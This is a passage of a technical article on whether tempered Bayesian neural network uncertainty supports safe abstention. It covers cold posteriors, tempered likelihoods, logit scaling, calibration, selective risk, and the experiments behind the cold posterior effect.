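# Whether tempered Bayesian neural network uncertainty is reliable enough for safe abstention

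## Bayesian neural networks and the argument for letting them abstain

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Ordinary training searches for a single setting that fits the data, but usually many others fit about as well. A BNN averages the predictions of all these settings, giving more influence to those that are more plausible given the data. When plausible settings give different answers for an input, the averaged prediction is uncertain.

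That indecision makes BNNs attractive for safety. An engineer can let a system answer when its uncertainty is low and have it abstain, meaning give no automatic answer or action, when its uncertainty is high. The confidence of ordinary networks is a poor guide to when to abstain. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that networks using the common ReLU unit approach complete confidence as an input is scaled further from the training data.

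Medical screening shows how abstention would work. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, built a benchmark from photographs of retinas, some with signs of a diabetic disease that can lead to blindness. In their pipeline, a model gives a diagnosis and an uncertainty estimate for each photograph. If the estimate is below a threshold, the diagnosis is issued without review; otherwise, a medical expert reviews the case. They write that good uncertainty estimates can be "a fail-safe against incorrect predictions".

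### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ sets out which weights count as plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training set. In classification it is the product, over all training examples, of the probability on the correct class. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

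$$p(w\mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The denominator only makes the total come to one. For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution (also called the Bayesian model average) averages the networks' predictions for the label $y$, with the posterior as the weighting:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

Ordinary training, which minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large weights, already finds the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. A BNN also averages predictions over the other possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability.

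The prior is the weak part of this method, because nobody has firm opinions about the right value of one weight among millions. The Gaussian is the default largely because it is mathematically convenient, and Arbel and colleagues report no theoretical evidence that it is better than the alternatives. Practitioners also often divide the log posterior by a temperature $T$ below 1, which makes the posterior sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. They do this because it tends to improve predictions on held-out data.

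### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the data don't determine which model is right (epistemic uncertainty). Collecting more training data can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Entropy puts both on one scale. For a list of class probabilities it is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for a fair coin. Band and colleagues use a standard identity to split the entropy of the predictive distribution:

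$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which network is right.

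Suppose a posterior contains just two networks, equally plausible. On a badly blurred scan, both give a 0.5 probability of disease. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. On a sharp scan with a kind of lesion that the training set lacked, one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

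A rule that uses only total uncertainty treats the two scans alike. Band and colleagues accept this because either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The distinction between them matters more for a tempered posterior, because a colder posterior concentrates on fewer networks. If only the network that gave 0.9 remained, the second scan's total uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits with no new evidence about the patient.

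The epistemic term also depends entirely on which networks are in the average. If all of them make the same mistake, it is zero.

### How practical methods stand in for the posterior

Nobody can compute the integral over weights exactly for a modern network. Practical methods instead produce a limited set of networks, or fit a simple distribution and draw networks from it, and then average the networks' predictions.

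Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape follows the posterior, starts each slide with a random push, and takes the end of the slide as a proposed new setting of the weights. An accept-or-reject step then corrects for errors in the simulation. If run for long enough, HMC yields samples from the true posterior, and researchers commonly call it the "gold standard", as *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes. But it requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a modest image network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each sample took 70,248 steps through the full training set, and the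 whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training.

HMC is a slightly imperfect reference because, although it captures the whole posterior in principle, no one can be certain that a given run was long enough. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed Izmailov and colleagues' convergence check, but some of the weights clearly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzed the same samples and found that separate runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image.

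Stochastic-gradient sampling reduces the computation by estimating each step from a small random batch of data. The basic version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is essentially ordinary training with added noise, which keeps the weights moving among good settings instead of settling on one. These methods usually drop HMC's accept-or-reject step, and the random batches distort the distribution the samples converge to. They therefore lose HMC's guarantee of converging to the posterior. Their samples come from a distribution near it, but it is hard to tell how near.

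Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) replaces sampling with optimisation. It gives each weight its own Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to bring the joint distribution as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. MFVI treats the weights as independent, so it ignores how they vary together. It also tends to settle on one peak of a posterior that has many. Arbel and colleagues judge that the independence assumption probably understates the overall uncertainty, which could lead a network to answer when it should abstain.

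The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, which sit at a peak of the posterior. The Gaussian's width in each direction depends on the curvature of the log posterior there, so it is wide where the log posterior falls gently and narrow where it falls steeply. It can capture correlations between weights, but it leaves out any other peaks. The matrix of curvatures has an entry for every pair of weights, so for large networks practitioners simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

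A deep ensemble is several networks, typically five to ten, trained separately from different starting points, with their predictions averaged. Its inventors offered it as a rival to Bayesian methods. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) follows later work in treating it as a rough posterior made of a few single points, each at its own peak. It covers several peaks, which MFVI and the Laplace approximation do not, but it ignores the spread of good settings around each one.

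Izmailov and colleagues compared several of these methods with HMC on CIFAR-10 and on a version corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so a lower value means the method is closer to HMC.

| Method | Agreement, clean images | Total variation, clean images | Agreement, corrupted images |
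|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC run against the others | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% |
| MFVI | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% |

Every method is further from HMC on the corrupted images, where it would be most useful to know what the real posterior implies. The order within the table is open to dispute, because Seligmann and colleagues used the same HMC samples to test newer methods and found that modern approximations around a single peak came closer to the posterior than deep ensembles did, with further gains from combining the two ideas. A finding about MFVI or an ensemble does not necessarily apply to Bayesian inference itself, and much of the evidence on BNN uncertainty comes from such approximations.

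### Calibration and held-out scores

A model's confidence is normally the probability it gives to its top class. Calibration is agreement between that stated confidence and the frequency of being right: among all predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and takes the average gap between accuracy and confidence, counting each bin by its size $n_b$:

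$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

ECE is an average, so it can hide a large error on a small group of predictions. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. On 950 of them its confidence is 0.96 and it gets 96% right. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.84 and it gets 44% right. The ECE is only 0.02, although the model is badly overconfident on the 50 scans where a second opinion would help most. For applications with little tolerance for risk, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) points to the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin and is 0.40 here. ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence as equally bad, so Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed version, which is negative for a mostly overconfident model.

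Held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label on data kept out of training. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct label scores −0.11, while a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6. The log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score when it predicts the true probabilities. The expected loss under any such rule splits into calibration and refinement, which is roughly how well the probabilities separate one outcome from another. Cooling a posterior can therefore improve the log-likelihood through either part, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

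Calibration is a property of a dataset, not of a single prediction, as Valdenegro-Toro stresses, because accuracy is defined only over a set of cases. It may therefore change when the cases change. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change, while the relation between input and label stays the same. Band and colleagues created a realistic shift by training on 35,126 scans from an American screening dataset and testing on 2,929 scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment and were visibly noisier.

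### Why calibration is not enough for abstention

To abstain, a system needs a confidence score $g(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It answers when $g(x) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers among cases answered}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

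Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective risk too. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes performance over all thresholds, and lower is better. AURC depends on whether the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and calibration does not ensure that it does.

The extreme case is a model that is right on 90% of scans and reports a confidence of 0.9 on every one. Its ECE is zero, and Valdenegro-Toro lists this among the ways to "cheat" calibration. On 1,000 scans, a threshold at or below 0.9 accepts all of them, including the 100 errors, and any higher threshold accepts none. Picking half the scans at random would leave about 50 errors in 500, still 10%. A model with the same accuracy that ranked all its correct answers above its errors could answer 900 scans without error. Statisticians have known about this problem for decades from weather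 forecasting. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) describes a forecaster who can be perfectly calibrated but useless by giving a 50% chance of rain every day.

Conversely, halving every confidence in a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but keeps the cases in the same order, so the system answers the same ones at any given coverage. More generally, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves selective risk unchanged. Temperature scaling, called logit scaling from here on to distinguish it from tempering a posterior, divides a trained network's output scores by a constant, and it can reorder cases slightly when there are several classes. In their image experiments, it consistently improved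 ECE but barely changed the gap between the model and a perfect ranking. Ensembles of five networks narrowed that gap the most, because averaging different networks' predictions reorders the cases. This is some evidence for averaging, and possibly for Bayesian averaging in particular.

Other work supports this, mostly on models that are not Bayesian. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that better calibration did not lead to better abstention. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three language models of increasing size on hard decisions. After the models abstained on their least confident 20% of decisions, their accuracy was 92.5%, 93.2% and 94.7%. The largest model was the best for deferral despite its higher ECE. This was partly because it makes fewer mistakes, but its confidence also separated right from wrong answers better after adjusting for accuracy.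 *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped so heavily that no threshold could have separated them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for abstention usually appears in a sentence or two. Seligmann and colleagues write that only if a model is confident exactly when it is likely to be correct does it make sense to rely on its confident predictions and to call a human expert for the rest. Applied to a tempered BNN and written out in full, the argument has five premises:

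1. The tempered predictive distribution is something one may act on.
2. Its confidence matches its accuracy on familiar data.
3. It becomes suitably uncertain when inputs change.
4. A threshold set in advance keeps errors among the answered cases below a target.
5. Whoever or whatever receives the remaining cases does better with them than the system would have done.

The conclusion is that the system may safely answer above the threshold and abstain below it. This conclusion depends on all five premises, because each can fail while the other four hold.

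Premise 1, that one may act on the tempered distribution, is the most philosophical. Arbel and colleagues trace the justification for Bayes' rule to mathematical arguments by Cox and by Savage, and someone who follows the rule can present the result as a rational degree of belief given the prior and the likelihood. Changing the temperature to get better test scores requires another justification. A good track record might provide one, but only for cases like those in the record, which don't include the scan with the unfamiliar lesion.

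Premise 2 concerns whether a BNN's stated confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary cases. A clinic may decide that a missed diagnosis is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and so refer any scan with more than a 5% chance of error. If predictions with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the clinic is not applying the policy it chose. It could ignore the stated probabilities and set the cut-off from its own labelled cases, but then the BNN would only rank the scans, and the labelled cases would supply the estimate of how often it errs.

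Then the clinic buys a new camera. The measurements from the old images may still hold for those images, but premise 3 is about the new ones. If the networks in the posterior all make the same mistakes on the new images, their average prediction will be wrong with high confidence, and the system won't send an expert the scans that most need review.

Premise 4 is a guarantee about the error rate on future answers, which good calibration on past data does not provide by itself. Huang (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort method" that offers only "empirical reliability", in contrast to the "certified reliability" of statistical procedures with a formal guarantee. A system can also easily reach a low error rate by answering almost nothing, so the premise matters only if the system still answers enough questions to be useful.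 That depends on how well its uncertainty estimates rank errors above correct answers.

Studies of uncertainty usually take premise 5 for granted. Band and colleagues score a model on the scans it keeps, and the score leaves out the expert's diagnoses of the scans it refers. The error rate on the kept scans can be very low while referred patients wait two months for an overworked specialist, and some of those patients would have been better off with the model's uncertain prediction on the first day.

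## What temperature means: cold posteriors, tempered likelihoods and scaled logits

The argument for abstention begins with a tempered posterior, but researchers use the word "temperature" for three different operations. Cooling the posterior and tempering the likelihood both change how much each network counts in the average, while scaling the logits changes only the output scores of a finished model. These operations affect abstention differently, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

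### Three operations and their names

A cold posterior raises the likelihood and the prior together to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

A tempered likelihood raises only the likelihood and leaves the prior as it was:

$$p_{\text{temp}}(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)$$

At $T = 1$ both are Bayes' rule. Logit scaling works on the output scores, called logits, before the classifier exponentiates and normalises them into probabilities. With $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $s$ for the constant:

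$$p_s(y=c\mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c/s}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/s}}$$

Most papers write $T$ for this constant too, although it has nothing to do with the distribution over weights.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply "cold" and "warm" to the whole posterior and treat likelihood tempering as a separate formulation. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, makes the same distinction. But Arbel and colleagues use "tempered posterior" when the whole posterior is scaled. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, temper only the likelihood and call the result a cold posterior when $T$ is below 1. They discuss it under the heading "Temperature Scaling", which is the usual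 name for logit scaling. Readers therefore have to check a paper's formula to know which operation it used.

Statisticians often also invert the scale. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) raise the likelihood to a power $\tau$ and call $\tau$ itself the "temperature" or "learning rate". Since $\tau = 1/T$, their temperature of 4 is $T = 0.25$, and a larger $\tau$ means a colder posterior. The resulting distribution is also called a power posterior, fractional posterior or α-posterior. Much of the statistical literature recommends $\tau$ below 1 as protection against a wrong model, which means warming the posterior rather than cooling it.

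### Counting the data more than once

The likelihood is a product over training examples, so raising it to the power $1/T$ has the same effect as including every example $1/T$ times. At $T = 0.25$, a thousand scans count as four thousand. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020), which named the cold posterior effect, describes cooling as overcounting the data in this way. The copies add no information about any patient, but the posterior narrows as if they did. Cheng and colleagues tried temperatures down to $10^{-7}$, at which each training image counts ten million times.

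Lowering the temperature therefore quickly magnifies small preferences between networks. If one setting of the weights is twice as plausible as another under Bayes' rule, it is 1,024 times as plausible at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the posterior's highest peak, the single network that best fits the data and the prior together. Ordinary training looks for that same network. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) instead describes the limit as a deep ensemble with one network at each peak. That is right if the peaks are equally high, and it may also describe a sampler that starts in several places and cannot cross between peaks at low temperature. In the exact posterior, though, any lower peak ends up with no probability.

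With a tempered likelihood, the prior loses influence as $T$ falls, and in the limit the posterior concentrates on the network that fits the data best.

Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero, a cold posterior with prior variance $v$ is identical to a tempered likelihood with prior variance $Tv$. The log prior is $-w^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, and dividing it by $T$ gives $-w^2/(2Tv)$ plus a constant, which is the log density of a Gaussian with variance $Tv$. Aitchison notes that one can absorb the difference between the two kinds of tempering into the prior variance.

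Cold posteriors and tempered likelihoods are comparable at the same temperature only after adjusting the prior. Suppose two teams both report $T = 0.01$ and a Gaussian prior with variance 1, but one cools the whole posterior and the other only the likelihood. The first team has in effect used a prior variance of 0.01, which pulls the weights towards zero a hundred times as strongly. With other priors, cooling can also change the shape of the distribution. The tails of a Cauchy prior, one of four kinds that Cheng and colleagues tested, fall off as $1/w^2$. At $T = 0.5$ they fall off as $1/w^4$, so cooling removes much of the extra probability that a Cauchy gives to very large weights compared with a Gaussian.

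### How training methods set the temperature

In stochastic-gradient sampling, the variance of the added noise is proportional to the temperature $T$. Wenzel and colleagues show that at $T = 0$ the noise vanishes and the basic form of their sampler becomes ordinary training with momentum. Reducing the noise cools the whole posterior, which is why sampling papers usually study cold posteriors. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) explains that tempering only the likelihood means keeping the noise at its $T = 1$ level and rescaling the likelihood.

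Tempering can also be accidental. Wenzel and colleagues found that an implementation mistake made one published method run at $T = 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The original code for another method accidentally used $T = 1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, which amounts to counting each example about 224 times.

Variational methods such as MFVI usually temper the likelihood instead, often without mentioning temperature. They choose a distribution $q$ over the weights that maximises

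$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term measures fit to the data, averaged over $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from the prior, which acts as a penalty. Bayes' rule requires $\lambda = 1$, but practitioners often use a smaller value because it gives better predictions. Wenzel and colleagues list published values from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$.

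Their appendix shows that this weight is a temperature. Suppose we want the $q$ closest to the posterior with a tempered likelihood. Writing out the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\text{temp}}\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on $q$, so we can drop it. Multiplying the rest by $T$ doesn't move the minimum and gives $T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w)) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)]$, which is the training objective above with its sign reversed and $\lambda = T$. A network trained with a KL weight of 0.1 therefore approximates a posterior that counts every example ten times. The approximation still has all the faults of MFVI.

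A single temperature may not get both the predictions and their uncertainty right. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer of $M$ units. When $M$ is large enough, untempered MFVI predictions in these networks fall back to the prior. The paper shrinks the temperature with width as $T = \tau/M^c$, where $\tau$ is a constant. The predicted mean begins to respond to the data at $c = 1/2$, but the variance keeps its prior value until $c = 1$. By then the mean has become the ordinary least-squares fit, as if there were no prior. No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. Real networks aren't linear, but this result is a reason not to assume that a temperature tuned for accuracy also gives the right variance.

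### A Gaussian example

An example with one unknown number shows what each kind of tempering does. Suppose the number is a drug's average effect, where a negative value means harm. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Four measurements average 2, and each has a noise variance of 4.

For Gaussians, precisions (one over the variance) add, and the posterior mean is an average weighted by precision. The four measurements together have a precision of $4/4 = 1$, the same as the prior. The posterior mean is therefore halfway between 0 and 2, at 1, and the posterior variance is $1/2$.

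A cold posterior at $T = 0.25$ multiplies both precisions by 4. The balance between data and prior stays the same, so the mean is still 1, but the variance falls to $1/8$. Tempering only the likelihood at the same $T$ raises its precision to 4 and leaves the prior's at 1. The mean moves to $(4 \times 2 + 1 \times 0)/5 = 1.6$ and the variance is $1/5$, the same posterior that sixteen measurements averaging 2 would give.

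| Posterior | Mean | Variance | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, $T = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 7.9% |
| Cold, $T = 0.25$ | 1 | 0.125 | 0.23% |
| Tempered likelihood, $T = 0.25$ | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

If the system recommends the drug only when the probability of harm is below 1%, it abstains under Bayes' rule but recommends the drug under either kind of tempering, even though the measurements are the same in all three rows.

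In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show that in Bayesian linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, cooling the posterior keeps the mean and multiplies the covariance by $T$, while tempering the likelihood moves the mean. They prefer cooling to correct the variance of a poor approximation, because it doesn't change a mean that is already correct. When the model itself is wrong, they would generally temper the likelihood.

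Tempering also changes the forecast of a single new measurement less than the table might suggest. The forecast variance is the posterior variance plus the measurement noise variance, so it is 4.5 under Bayes' rule, 4.125 for the cold posterior and 4.2 for the tempered likelihood. As Wilson and Izmailov point out, tempering the likelihood and assuming less noisy data can give the same posterior but different predictions. Here, the tempered likelihood gives the exact Bayesian posterior for a model with noise variance $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. That model would forecast the next measurement with variance $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$, whereas the tempered model still uses a noise variance of 4 for prediction.

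With plenty of data, temperature hardly matters in an example like this. If there were 400 measurements averaging 2, the Bayesian mean would be 1.98 and the tempered mean 1.995. McLatchie and colleagues prove this more generally for models whose posterior concentrates on a single parameter setting as data accumulate. They add that BNNs never meet the proof's assumptions, so a large training set doesn't guarantee that the choice of temperature is harmless.

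### How cooling changes which cases a system defers

In the drug example, cooling made the best guess more certain without changing it. In a classifier, cooling can also change which of two cases looks safer to answer.

Suppose a posterior contains two networks, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. On input A, both give a probability of 0.8 to the predicted class. On input B, the more plausible network gives 0.95 and the other gives 0.55. The averaged confidence on B is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.79$, below A's 0.80, so a system with limited expert time would defer B first.

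A cold posterior raises both weights to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one. At $T = 0.2$, they are $0.6^5 = 0.078$ and $0.4^5 = 0.010$ before rescaling, and about 0.88 and 0.12 after.

| $T$ | Weights | Confidence on A | Confidence on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| limit at 0 | 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

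The networks agree on input A, so its confidence is the same at every $T$. B's confidence rises as $T$ falls and passes A's at about $T = 0.79$. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.15, answering has the lower expected loss when confidence is above 0.85. At $T = 1$ the system abstains on both inputs. Below about $T = 0.37$, it answers B but still abstains on A.

Cooling from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.2$ lowers the epistemic uncertainty about B from 0.17 to 0.09 bits, even though the networks disagree as much as before. We can't tell from the algebra whether answering B is a good decision. It is if the more plausible network deserved a weight far above 0.6 before cooling. But if the less plausible network is the accurate one, the system will be wrong on 45% of cases like B, and each error is penalized three times as heavily as an abstention.

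With a tempered likelihood, the result depends on whether the 0.6 came from the data or the prior. If the prior gave the networks equal weight and the data favoured the first, the numbers are the same as in the table. If both networks fit the data equally well and the 0.6 came entirely from the prior, tempering the likelihood leaves the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, and B stays at 0.79. A cold posterior still raises B to 0.90 in that case, solely by exaggerating the prior.

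In a real posterior, each of these "networks" would be a whole region of similar weight settings, and cooling can reverse which region dominates. Suppose one peak is twice as high as another but covers a tenth of the volume. At $T = 1$, the higher peak holds about 17% of their combined probability. At $T = 0.2$, the height ratio grows from 2 to $2^5 = 32$, and the higher peak holds about 76%.

### Why logit scaling is different

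*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended logit scaling as a simple remedy for badly calibrated networks. The logits are divided by a constant $s$, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the labels in a held-out set. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a larger $s$ never changes the predicted class and always raises the entropy of the prediction, unless the probabilities are already equal. They also warn that if the classifier gets every held-out case right, the fitted $s$ goes to 0, which means complete confidence in every prediction. This can easily happen with a small set, and one of their remedies is to forbid values of $s$ below 1.

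For a single classifier with two classes, logit scaling can't change how cases rank by confidence. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the larger gaps larger. For the averaged probabilities at $T = 1$, dividing the logits by 2 lowers A from 0.80 to 0.67 and B from 0.79 to 0.66, so the system would still defer B before A. Rescaling may still move cases across a fixed threshold such as 0.85.

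This holds only if the scaling comes after the averaging. Halving each network's logits before averaging gives A 0.67 and B 0.70, which reverses their order even though the posterior weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. A report that someone "applied temperature scaling to a BNN" therefore leaves it unclear whether the same cases went to the expert.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence even for a single classifier. Suppose the classifier gives one input probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. Halving the logits lowers the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.51 respectively, which reverses their order. The first falls further because softening raises the weaker classes relative to the top one, and the first input has two weaker classes with substantial probability, while the second has one.

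Rabanser and Papernot consider such changes of order rare. These changes can still affect a comparison of methods. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that rescaling the logits shifts the risk–coverage curve without changing accuracy. The paper warns that the choice of scale alone could make a confidence score look better or worse at abstention, and that no scale is the natural one.

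## The experiments that found the cold posterior effect, and those that did not

If the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate, a BNN should predict best at $T = 1$, where it follows Bayes' rule. In early 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that two ordinary networks predicted better at much lower temperatures. Other teams have since repeated the experiment with a more exact sampler, different training practices, smaller datasets and game-playing agents. Differences between their set-ups explain much of why some found the effect and others didn't.

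### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues trained the first network, a 20-layer image classifier called ResNet-20, on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The second, a CNN-LSTM, classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and drew networks from the posterior with a stochastic-gradient sampler. They then averaged the predictions of 27 networks for the photographs and 7 for the reviews, and repeated the sampling and averaging at a range of temperatures.

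On CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy both improved clearly once $T$ fell below 1/10, and they stayed better than at $T = 1$ down to $T = 10^{-4}$. (Cross-entropy is the held-out log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better.) At $T = 1$ the averaged prediction was correct on 88.2% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 92.2% for a single network from ordinary training, even though averaging needs far more computation. The average at $T = 10^{-4}$ beat the ordinary network. On IMDB the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2, and $T = 1$ again did worse than ordinary training.

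The comparison with ordinary training isn't quite even. Averaging 27 networks usually beats using one, whether or not they come from a posterior, so it is unsurprising that the cold average won. On IMDB, the ordinary network began to overfit after about ten passes through the data, and Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any pass, which favors the ordinary network. Neither point affects the comparison between temperatures, which defines the cold posterior effect.

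Cooling also improved two measures of uncertainty on the test sets for both tasks, so the gain in accuracy did not come with worse probabilities. The measures were ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

The effect persisted under several changes to the set-up. It appeared at every prior variance tested on CIFAR-10, although the smallest variance gave poor results at all temperatures. In simple fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider.

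### Checks on the sampler

A bad sampler could produce the same pattern. If its samples at $T = 1$ came from a distorted version of the posterior, we could learn nothing about Bayes' rule from the poor predictions. Wenzel and colleagues therefore spent much of their paper on this possibility.

Their sampler gives each weight a momentum, like a moving particle. When the simulation is accurate, the momenta follow a known Gaussian distribution. To check this, the researchers computed a "kinetic temperature" for each group of weights from the size of its momenta. About 99% of these temperatures should fall inside a 99% interval. With two refinements to the sampler, 98.9% did on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on IMDB, compared with 67.6% and 38.4% without them. One refinement adapts the simulation to each layer, and the other repeatedly shrinks the step size and collects a network only when the steps are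 smallest.

Classification accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Only 90.5% of the kinetic temperatures from one version of the CIFAR-10 sampler fell in the interval, yet that version classified 88.0% of the images correctly, almost the same as the version that sampled accurately.

They also tested three more specific explanations:

- Random batches add noise to each step. On both tasks, some temperature below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried.
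- An average of 27 networks may be too small for a posterior as varied as the one at $T = 1$. They extrapolated to an infinite number of networks and estimated a cross-entropy of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, only slightly better than the measured 0.358 and still worse than the cold results.
- Sampling might destroy some benefit of the way ordinary training starts. They trained a network normally, sampled for 500 passes through the data, and then resumed normal training. It recovered its original performance.

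The last check used artificial data for which $T = 1$ had to be best on average. Wenzel and colleagues drew a small network from the prior, used it to label random inputs, and trained a BNN with the same kind of prior on 100 of these examples. Any benefit from cooling would have pointed to a faulty sampler. Their sampler and HMC gave nearly identical results, and both predicted best at $T = 1$.

This makes a gross error in the sampler unlikely, but the artificial networks had at most three layers of ten units, and a ResNet is much harder to sample. The momentum check can also miss errors, because a simulation can have perfectly distributed momenta without ever reaching an important region of the posterior. Noci, Roth and colleagues monitored the same diagnostics in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) and conceded that their sampling could be inaccurate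 even though the diagnostics matched.

### Earlier papers that had already cooled the posterior

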